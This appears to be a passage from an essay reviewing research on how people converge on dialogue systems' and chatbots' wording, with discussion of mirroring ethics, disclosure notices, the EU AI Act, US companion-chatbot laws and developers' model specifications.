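Wording also affected how often the system recognised a destination. It did so in 82% of answers to "Where do you want to go to?" and 72% of answers to "Where are you going to?" Stoyanchev and Stent conclude that designers can word questions to guide callers towards answers the system can use. However, only about 2% of answers to these questions contained one of the verbs, so copying the verb can't explain most of the difference. The figures also include destinations the system got wrong.

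In *Lexical entrainment of real users in the let's go spoken dialog system*, Parent and Eskenazi (2010) used a year of calls transcribed by people, which avoided the speech recogniser's errors. They found that callers adapted their vocabulary to the system's, and that changing the system's words changed the callers' words.

According to *Nontrivial Lexical Convergence in a Geography-Themed Game* (Bergqvist, Manuvinakurike and colleagues, 2020), Parent and Eskenazi's results suggest that callers adopt everyday words more easily than unnatural or harder ones. Bergqvist and colleagues had 32 people describe the positions of countries on a map to Nellie, an agent that a researcher was secretly operating. Some players started with words such as *above* and *left*, so Nellie asked them questions such as "Is it to the west of Hungary?" Compass directions made up 15% of these players' location words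 at first and 65% after Nellie had stopped prompting them. Players who started with compass directions heard *left* and *right* from Nellie but did not change their wording significantly.

Bergqvist and colleagues think people adopt a system's words when those words make more sense for the task, as compass directions do for a map. But the two groups had only ten and seven players, so the difference between them needs replication.

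### Helping a listener that seems limited

Callers may adopt a system's wording because they think it needs help. That would fit the finding in *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment* that people copy a computer's words more when it seems less capable. Similarly, Branigan and colleagues describe native English speakers who adopted a non-native partner's phrase for a rocking chair, "the chair that can go back and forth", when the partner was having trouble understanding.

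*Let's Talk about Dialogue* describes spoken experiments in which people copied words as well as grammar as much from a person as from a computer. They also copied a robotic voice no more than a humanlike one, although people had rated the robotic voice as less competent. These results fit priming better than the explanation that users adapt because they doubt the system's ability. If such doubt were the only cause, there would be little reason for concern, because people would return to their usual words as systems improved. Priming, however, should work with capable chatbots too.

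Priming also makes convergence hard to resist, because people seldom notice it. Branigan and colleagues report that people questioned after an experiment very rarely say they noticed copying a partner's grammar or pronunciation, and only sometimes say they noticed copying aspects of language related to meaning.

### Do a chatbot's words outlast the conversation?

*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tests whether people keep a chatbot's words after they stop talking to it. The July 2026 version includes a preregistered experiment in which 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot running GPT-4o. In each of 12 rounds, the chatbot described one of six pictures, and the player tried to find it and then described it aloud. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to use only one word from each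 of nine pairs, such as *mug* and *cup* or *fix* and *repair*.

After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures without the chatbot. They used a word 58% of the time if the chatbot had used it, compared with 23% if it had used the alternative. Only 15 of the 496 players had noticed the pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary.

The researchers assigned the words at random, so the chatbot caused the difference. But three minutes is too short to show that it changed anyone's habits. The players were also describing the new pictures for an imagined future player of the same game, and some may have treated the chatbot's words as the game's terms. The effect was smaller when they chose which of two words they preferred. They picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no influence. Nobody played with a human partner, so the experiment doesn't show that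 chatbots influence vocabulary more than people do.

To look for signs of a longer-lasting change, Yakura and colleagues analysed 737,083 hours of podcasts screened for unscripted conversation. They first had GPT models polish human writing and found that *delve* was the word whose use increased most. They then used a synthetic control to estimate how often podcasters would have said *delve* if ChatGPT had never existed. The control was a weighted mixture of other words whose use had followed the same course as *delve* in the six years before ChatGPT's release.

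Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology episodes containing *delve* was 44% above this estimate (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The share was about 30% above the estimate in education and business podcasts and slightly below it in sports podcasts, though the education result narrowly missed significance. Of the 36 words the GPT models favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so. When the researchers repeated the analysis with false, earlier release dates, they found no such effect, which is evidence against the explanation that the trend had already begun.

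The use of *delve* then began to fall around mid-2024 and ended up 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts. By then the word was becoming notorious as a sign of AI writing, and GPT-4o had replaced GPT-3.5 in the free version of ChatGPT. Speakers may therefore have avoided *delve* deliberately or heard it less. *Boast*, *meticulous* and *showcase*, which attracted less attention, stayed more common.

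The podcasts can't show how any individual's speech changed, because the researchers didn't know who had used ChatGPT. A host could have picked up *delve* from a guest or from an article that a model had polished. The software that screened out scripted speech was right about 90% of the time, so some hosts may have been reading text that ChatGPT wrote. The synthetic control also works only if ChatGPT did not affect the comparison words. Still, ChatGPT probably had some influence on speech, given the timing of the effect and its concentration in words that ChatGPT overuses.

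Yakura and colleagues found that podcasters' use of *delve* rose with no matching decline in the words that the models avoided, so podcasters may have added to their vocabulary without losing other words. To find out whether people are starting to speak more alike, researchers would need to measure how much speech differs from person to person.

### Is writing becoming more alike?

One such measure comes from Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. They analysed more than 880,000 texts, including Reddit stories, news articles, academic papers and political speeches. They also had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite thousands of human-written texts. According to Nature Asia's press release on the study, *Artificial intelligence* (2026),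 rewriting reduced variation in writing complexity by 21% to 50%. The rewrites mostly preserved the meaning of the texts.

The measure is variance, according to the abstract quoted by The Living Library. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the standard deviation fell by only 11% to 29%. For example, if the reading levels of a collection of essays had a standard deviation of 4 school grades, it would fall to between 2.8 and 3.6.

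Rewriting also made software six percentage points less accurate, on average, at guessing authors' personal characteristics from their texts. Nature Asia presents this as a problem for psychologists, healthcare providers and recruiters, who use language to assess people. Some writers might welcome it if they don't want a recruiter's software to infer their personality from a cover letter.

The rewriting test compares the same texts before and after editing, so it shows that these models make the texts they edit more alike. It does not show that people who use the models change how they write. A student who has a chatbot polish every essay may still write the first draft as before.

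Sourati and colleagues also followed published writing over time. SCIMEX's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) reports that variability dropped sharply when ChatGPT appeared, and that complexity continued to fall where people used language models more. This part of the study can't separate people who have changed how they write from people who paste in a model's sentences. Researchers would need unassisted writing from the same people over several years to do that.

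The figures may also overstate the effect of current models. In the tests by Yakura and colleagues, GPT-5 no longer overused most of the words that earlier GPT models had overused. But a model that no longer overuses words like *delve* can still make everyone's sentences equally long, so researchers would need to repeat the rewriting test on current models.

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), a review of research from several fields, argues that more uniform language also risks more uniform reasoning, which could weaken collective intelligence. The effect on reasoning is harder to establish, because two people who both say *delve* instead of *explore* can still disagree about the subject they are discussing.

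### Voices, accents and allegiance

Speech reveals more about a person than typing does, because nobody can talk without an accent and intonation. In the position paper *Will AI shape the way we speak?* (2025), Székely, Miniota and Hejná argue that people who often talk to AI voices could pick up the voices' accent and intonation. They cite a Glasgow study that linked two features of London pronunciation, one of which is saying *think* as "fink", to viewers' psychological engagement with characters in *EastEnders*, a soap opera set in London. Székely and colleagues expect AI voices to have more influence than television because they answer their listeners and can adapt to them.

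Székely and colleagues suggest that companies and political movements could exploit users' tendency to pick up a system's way of speaking by giving a voice an accent or style that signals allegiance to a brand or cause. Users might adopt it without realising. Székely and colleagues also worry that default voices will present the speech of already dominant groups as normal.

The idea that dialogue systems change how their users speak is so far mostly conjecture. People do adjust their pitch and speaking rate when talking with a machine, but Székely and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether the adjustment carries over into everyday speech. Some people may resist it. Synthetic speech should make the question easier to study, because researchers can change one feature of a voice, such as its accent, and keep everything else the same.

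### Who benefits, and who has to adapt?

A physics tutor that gets a student to say *momentum* is teaching what the student came to learn, and the word is useful outside the lesson. Intended changes of this kind need little defence. Let's Go is also fairly easy to defend, because callers wanted to find a bus, the operators wanted to understand them, and wording that the system recognised helped both. The nudge was also mild, since callers could still answer "downtown" or phrase the request in their own way.

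Even if both sides benefit, it is still an open question which side should adapt. Callers whose English differed most from the system's had to adjust the most, although the designers could do some of the adjusting for them. When Raux and Eskenazi added 1,308 sentences from non-native speakers to the data used to build the system, the share of words missing from its vocabulary fell by more than half. They also changed its grammar to accept sentences such as "I want to arrive the airport at five". These changes helped native speakers as well. Steering was still needed, because the system made 48 errors for every 100 words from non-native speakers even after the changes.

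The fairest approach is for the system to adapt first and steer users only when that fails. In *Automated two-way entrainment to improve spoken dialog system performance* (2013), Lopes, Eskenazi and Trancoso proposed a system that adopts the user's words and suggests others only if the user's words make it perform worse. Callers may respond well to this approach, because Stoyanchev and Stent found in *Concept Form Adaptation in Human-Computer Dialog* (2009) that callers' tendency to copy the way Let's Go gave times depended partly on whether the system seemed to adapt to them.

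Steering could still harm users if they carried machine-friendly language into the rest of their lives. *Interacting With AI Might Make You Act 'More Robot-Like', Researchers Warn* (Nield, 2026) describes a theory that customers who deal with service robots will gradually suppress their quirks to get better responses, but the paper that proposed the theory included no tests on people.

*How desirable is alignment between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?* considers both systems that adapt to their users' language and users who adapt to the system's. Mirroring could help older people, who can find it harder to work out unfamiliar words from context, and people using a second language, who often process it more slowly. Users can also benefit from adapting to the system. In a study the paper cites, early hints about what to say made a smart-home system easier for older people to use.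 But a language model's style is a statistical average of many people's, so users who move towards it might lose differences in their speech that come from their age, gender or other languages.

The paper adds that this may be acceptable when people are talking to a machine. That seems right if the change doesn't carry over into how they talk to other people. People have long typed clipped phrases into search engines without talking that way to their friends, but the podcasts are a reason to doubt that such changes are always limited to machines.

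Unplanned drift towards one company's style is harder to justify than teaching or steering, because it has no clear benefit for the user or the company. It may also do harm. Yakura and colleagues warn that listeners could come to associate words such as *delve* with low skill or uncritical use of AI. This would be especially unfair to non-native speakers, who may have used a chatbot to make their English sound more formal.

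One reply is that language has always changed without anyone's consent. Children pick up slang from television and office workers pick up jargon from managers, and few people think this wrongs them. If ChatGPT makes *meticulous* more common, it is hard to say who has lost anything.

The stronger objection is that AI concentrates this influence in a few companies. Millions of people talk to the same model, and its developer can promote or remove a word for all of them at once. The odds that a scientific abstract contained *delve* rose about 380-fold when GPT-3.5 Turbo edited it, but fell below those for the originals when GPT-5 did.

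That power would matter more with loaded words. Branigan and colleagues give the example of opposing advocates who say *fetus* and *unborn child* and refuse to use each other's term because of its connotations. Yakura and colleagues tested harmless pairs such as *mug* and *cup*, so their experiment doesn't show that people would take up a loaded term as readily. People with firm views would probably notice and refuse, but those who had not yet formed a view might not. A company that chose a term to influence them would be using the kind of hidden influence that many philosophers call manipulation.

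A system can avoid some of these problems by letting users decide what they want from it. *How desirable is alignment between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?* suggests that people could choose between a language teacher that holds them to a particular language and register and a conversation partner that puts ease first. Someone preparing for a job interview in English might want the teacher in the morning and the conversation partner in the evening.

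### Does mirroring protect variety?

Mirroring should slow any drift towards a single style, because a system that already talks like its user gives the user less to converge on. A simple model shows how. Let *m* be the share of the gap between its default style and the user's that the system closes by mirroring, and let *c* be the share of the remaining gap that the user closes in each conversation. Then

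new gap = old gap × (1 − c(1 − m))

Suppose a chatbot's sentences average 20 words by default, a user's average 10, and *c* is 0.1. Without mirroring, the user's average rises to 11 words after one conversation and about 16.5 after ten. If the chatbot closes half the gap, its sentences average 15 words at first, and the user's average reaches only about 14 after ten conversations. If it mirrors completely, the user stays at 10. A second user who starts at 30 words would move down by the same amounts. After ten conversations, the two users would be about 7 words apart without mirroring, 12 with half mirroring and 20 with full mirroring.

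People change their language more readily in the model than in reality, where users accept some words and reject others. The model also shows that mirroring protects only the features that a system mirrors. Kou and colleagues found that commercial chatbots picked up some British spelling but hardly any informal or African American English. Speakers of less prestigious varieties may therefore get the least protection, although many of them would not want a chatbot to imitate their dialect.

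Mirroring could also narrow each person's language, even though it preserves differences between people. If a system always matches a user's 10-word sentences, it never shows the user how a longer one might work. A child who says *slow down* to a tutor that always says it back won't learn *decelerate* from that tutor.

A system can match some of a user's language habits while still introducing new language. For example, it could use a British student's spelling and usual sentence length, but include an unfamiliar word whenever the topic called for one. Introducing new language matters more for a child who does most of their talking about a subject with a single tutor than for most adults, who also get new words from books, colleagues and friends.

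## Should users be told that a system is adapting to them?

A student who doesn't know that a tutoring system copies their wording can't object to the copying or ask for more of it. Telling students also makes it harder for a company to use mirroring as a hidden influence. But a notice such as "This tutor adapts to you" leaves out what the system has inferred about the student and why the company wants it to adapt.

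### Four things a school could tell a student

The table gives sample wording for a physics tutor used by 12-year-olds.

| What the student learns | Sample wording | What the student or a parent can do |
|---|---|---|
| The tutor is a machine | "I'm a computer program, not a person." | Decide what to confide, and check answers with a teacher |
| It adapts its language | "I often reuse your words. Ask me if you want the textbook ones." | Ask for another style, and question familiar wording |
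| What it has inferred | "I've guessed that you're new to physics and still learning English. Is that right?" | Correct a wrong guess |
| Whose aim the adaptation serves | "I use your words to make physics easier to follow. The company that made me earns no more if you stay longer." | Judge whether the company's interests conflict with the student's |

A student who knows that the tutor is a program may still assume that every classmate gets the same explanation. The student can't tell from the statement "I'm a computer program" that a phrase in the tutor's answer came from their own last message.

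Telling students that a tutor copies their wording matters when that wording is wrong. If the tutor repeats a student's *force* where the right word is *momentum*, a student who thinks the tutor chose the word independently will take this as confirmation, while one who knows about the copying has a reason to ask whether *force* is correct.

A notice about adaptation also has to be true. An instruction to mirror may have little effect, and models often mirror without one. A company should therefore measure how much its tutor mirrors students before describing the tutor as adaptive or neutral.

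Showing students what the tutor has inferred is most useful when the inference is wrong. If the tutor assumed from a hurried message that a student's English was weak, the student could correct this in a few seconds. But being told "Your English is weak" could discourage a child, so the tutor might ask, "Would shorter sentences help?" and leave the full profile for a teacher to check. Parents may want to see it too, although it could reveal things the child would rather keep private.

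Some systems have no user profile to show, because a language model can adapt within one conversation without recording any inferences about the user. If a student asks why its style changed, the model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with the actual cause.

The company's aim matters most for judging whether mirroring is manipulative, but it is also the hardest thing for users to verify. A notice that says "We adapt to improve your experience" could describe a tutor that explains things clearly or one that keeps children online. The notice would be more informative if it said which result led the company to keep the feature, such as higher test scores or longer sessions. A 12-year-old can't do much with that information, but a school can ask to see the results before it buys the tutor.

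### Does telling people change what they do?

Telling people about an influence often fails to remove it. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document stating what medical treatment they would want if they became too ill to say. The researchers told some participants about the form's default option before they chose and told the others afterwards, letting them revise their choices. The default still influenced what participants chose.

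This result suggests that a notice may not protect users from an influence they would reject, but that a company with a good aim may lose little by being open about mirroring. If mirroring helps students because familiar words are easier to understand, it should still help after they learn why the tutor uses those words.

Labels on AI-written arguments have also had little effect on persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. Some participants were told that an AI had written it, some were told that a human expert had, and others saw no label. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Over 90% of participants who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far opinions moved.

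Warnings about personalisation are closer to a notice about mirroring. In *Warning People That They Are Being Microtargeted Fails to Eliminate Persuasive Advantage* (2025), Carrella, Simchon and colleagues tested such warnings on political advertisements matched to readers' personalities. The matched advertisements remained more persuasive even when readers were warned. However, the advertisements matched readers in content, not in form.

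Notices can still affect trust. The literature review in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites three studies in which telling or reminding users that AI had written a text reduced their trust. This is compatible with the finding on persuasion, since people can trust a source less and still find its argument convincing.

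Lower trust is an improvement only if people become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a tutor gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and a student accepts 76 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones. The student judges 80 answers correctly by accepting 76 right ones and rejecting 4 wrong ones. If a notice about the adaptation makes the student accept a quarter fewer of each kind, or 57 right answers and 12 wrong ones, the student judges only 65 correctly. If the notice instead led the student to accept 74 right answers and 8 wrong ones, the total would rise to 86.

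According to the same review, one study found that disclaimers that stayed on the screen tended to make people rely on the model more appropriately. Other measures could reduce over-reliance but slowed decisions. The disclaimers were about relying on a language model in general and did not mention adaptation.

A detailed explanation can make people rely on a system more than they should. Marusich and colleagues gave 320 people predictions from GPT-4o about whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Some people saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made people follow the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and did not significantly improve their accuracy. A long, fluent account of why a tutor adapts might likewise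 make students trust it too much, so a short notice seems safer.

No participants in these experiments were told that a chatbot was copying their language. Researchers could test the effect of a notice saying so with four groups of students. Two groups would use a tutor that mirrors their language and two would use one that doesn't, and one group in each pair would see the notice. The tutor would make the same few mistakes in every group. If mirroring led students to miss more of these mistakes, a good notice would remove that difference without making them reject more of the tutor's correct answers.

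### Can notices spoil a conversation?

People use a tutor to learn physics, and constant comments on its style would interrupt the lesson. If a spoken tutor gave 60 replies in a half-hour lesson and added a 12-word notice to each, the notices would take up almost five minutes at 150 words a minute. They would also offset some of the effort that mirroring saves.

Students would also soon stop paying attention to repeated notices. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which concern notices that a user is dealing with AI, call this "banner blindness". They advise providers to fit notices to the setting and the audience. One prominent notice before the first interaction is likely to be enough in most cases, but reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier settings, such as when children use the system or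 when users may become attached to an AI companion.

A similar approach would work for adaptation. The tutor could explain it once before the first lesson and keep a small label on the screen that opens the explanation again. It could remind the student when something important changes, such as when it begins to store a profile. A student who asks "Why are you talking like me?" should always get an honest answer.

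Human teachers simplify their language without announcing it, and students can usually assume they do this to teach. Students know much less about a company's reasons, so there is more need to tell them when a dialogue system adapts to them. The case for a notice is stronger still when the company earns money from longer sessions or from selling something to the student. When a school pays a fixed price and the mirroring only makes explanations clearer, a one-sentence notice at the start is probably enough.

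### Notices or controls?

Students need a way to change what the tutor is doing, as well as a notice explaining it. The simplest control is a switch that turns mirroring off. Deleting the instruction to mirror may not be enough to stop the mirroring. The company would have to instruct the model to keep to a particular style and then check that it did.

Many users will also keep the default setting, so a company that turns mirroring on by default makes the choice for them, even if it offers a switch. The experiment on advance directives suggests that a default keeps much of its influence even when people know about it.

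A tutoring system with one fixed style doesn't need a profile of each student, and a teacher can inspect how it talks to everyone. But somebody has to pick the style, and textbook English would suit some students much better than others. Students also lose whatever mirroring adds to comprehension.

A visible profile would give users finer control. It might list entries such as "prefers British spelling", "usually writes short sentences" and "still learning English", each with a button to edit or delete it. Few 12-year-olds would read the list, but a teacher could review it once a term.

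*How desirable is alignment between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?* suggests letting users choose between a language teacher and a conversation partner. This choice is easier to understand. A physics tutor could offer two buttons, "Teach me the proper terms" and "Help me get the idea first". The buttons would also show students that the tutor can talk in more than one way, so they would partly serve as a notice.

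*The Adaptation Paradox* recommends personalisation that users can see and direct, rather than mirroring they can't see. But its evidence for user control comes from people who designed a chatbot's picture, and choosing how a chatbot talks may not have the same effect.

Settings that let users choose a system's style have limits with children, who may choose the style that requires the least effort. A teacher could let students pick casual wording but require the tutor to introduce every technical term in the lesson. Users also need to know the system's aim before they can choose sensibly, and the settings don't reveal it, since a company could design every option to lengthen sessions.

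### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act bans certain practices in Article 5 and requires disclosure in Article 50. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and regulators have to assess each case individually.

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques only if they seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban can apply even when nobody intended to manipulate. In that respect, the ban is closer to Kenton and colleagues' definition of manipulation than to Susser and colleagues'.

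Ordinary mirroring falls well short of this. A tutor that says *ball* instead of *projectile* does not impair anyone's decisions, and if mirroring keeps a student working on fractions for five extra minutes, that is not significant harm. A companion that matched a user's despair and led them towards self-harm might be covered. Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of their age, disability or social or economic situation, but also requires significant harm.

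The ban on inferring emotions is more likely to affect a school. Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act, quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban doesn't mention biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour, but the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system does, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out. The Commission's guidance on the ban follows that definition.

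The type of data therefore matters. *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) classifies voices, facial expressions and keystrokes as biometric data, but not written text. Observing an expression also differs from inferring the emotion behind it, so a system may register that someone is smiling but may not conclude that the person is happy.

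By the same reasoning, a school tutor could probably measure a student's pitch and move its own pitch closer. But if it used the student's pitch to infer frustration and spoke more gently as a result, it would break the ban on inferring emotions from biometric data. A typed tutor could infer frustration from the words "this is stupid" without breaking the ban, but not from how hard or fast the student typed. The ban therefore restricts some voice tutors that adapt to mood but does not affect most text tutors.

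Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI (Article 50(1)). The European Commission explicitly includes educational chatbots. Its guidelines accept a plain statement such as "You are interacting with an AI system", but not a vague label such as "assistant" or a sentence in the terms and conditions. If children may use the system, the notice must suit their age. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

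This duty doesn't require anyone to tell users that a system mirrors them, but mirroring could make the duty harder to avoid. A provider can omit the notice when it is obvious that the user is dealing with AI, and the guidelines list writing patterns, speech patterns and advanced personalised interaction among the factors that affect this. A chatbot that picks up a user's slang may seem more human, which would weaken the provider's case for omitting the notice. The exception doesn't apply to systems that the general public, including children, can use.

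The guidelines go slightly further for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts. An agent should disclose that it is AI and also whom it is acting for. A customer would then know which company a sales agent represented, but the agent would not have to explain why it used the customer's slang.

Article 50(3) of the AI Act covers some of the inferences a system makes about people. Organisations that legally use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, such as estimating age from voice, must tell the people exposed to it, though telling them does not make a banned system legal. A school whose tutoring system guessed children's ages from their voices to choose a suitable register would therefore generally have to tell the children, but the Act would not require it to explain why it did so.

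Data protection law comes closer to requiring the other disclosures. A stored record of how a named student writes is personal data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the student is generally entitled to know what the record is for, see it and have mistakes corrected. A school could meet much of this duty by showing students their profiles. The law is less helpful when a model adapts within a conversation and stores no separate description of the student.

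EU consumer law also prohibits misleading omissions about a product's main characteristics. Parents might have a complaint if a company sold them a tutor "designed purely for learning" after choosing its style to lengthen sessions, but they would have none if the style only made the tutor's wording clearer.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, changed several dates in the AI Act but not the starting date for Article 50(1). Two new bans took effect on 2 December 2026, covering AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and those that produce child sexual abuse material. Older generative systems also had to start marking their output in machine-readable form by that date. These marks help people detect AI-generated content but do not show whether its style was adapted to a user.

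The regulation also postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. In education, these uses include evaluating what students have learned and deciding who is admitted. A tutor that only explains physics may never fall under those rules, but one that also grades students could.

### US state laws on companion chatbots

California and New York were among the first US states to regulate companion chatbots. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to tell users at the start of a conversation that they are not communicating with a human, and to repeat this at least every three hours if the conversation continues. The opening notice is required no more than once a day.

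California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. Operators must always disclose this to users they know are minors, and by default the chatbot must remind those users at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. The law also requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

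These laws define the systems they cover partly by how they adapt. California's definition refers to "adaptive, human-like responses", and New York's refers to systems that remember earlier conversations and users' preferences to personalise the interaction. But neither law requires a notice that the system adapts. A companion could remind a teenager every three hours that it is not human without disclosing that it copies the teenager's way of speaking.

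California's and New York's laws may not cover a school tutor. California's applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, while New York's applies to systems designed to simulate a relationship. A program that explains momentum and then stops does none of these things. A tutor that remembered a student's worries and asked about them the next day would be harder to classify.

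### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published documents describing how their models should behave. The documents are aims for training, not guarantees, but they address influence more directly than the notice requirements do.

OpenAI's Model Spec treats most matters of style as defaults that developers and users can change, but it is stricter about substance. The facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrased the question, and the model should not change its position just to agree with the user. A tutor that follows the Model Spec may therefore say *ball* to one student and *projectile* to another, but it must tell both that gravity slows it down.

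The Model Spec says that a model should not steer users to pursue its own agenda, or mislead them by withholding information that would materially change their decisions. But it also allows a model to keep a developer's instructions confidential, which makes the rule on withholding information hard to apply to mirroring. The public learned that ChatGPT had been instructed to match the user's tone because someone extracted the instruction.

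Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, allows Claude to adapt its tone and style to the setting while keeping the same underlying values. It says Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, and should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency. It also says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

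This test separates the two tutors that talk about fractions as pieces of pizza. A tutor could easily tell a student "I'm using your words because they make this easier to follow", but not "I'm using your words so that you'll stay longer." The model can apply the test only if it knows the reason, though. An operator may instruct it to match the student's style without saying why, and the model could then sincerely tell the student that this was for clarity when the operator had chosen the style to lengthen sessions. The operator therefore has to be responsible for disclosing the aim, because it knows what the aim is.
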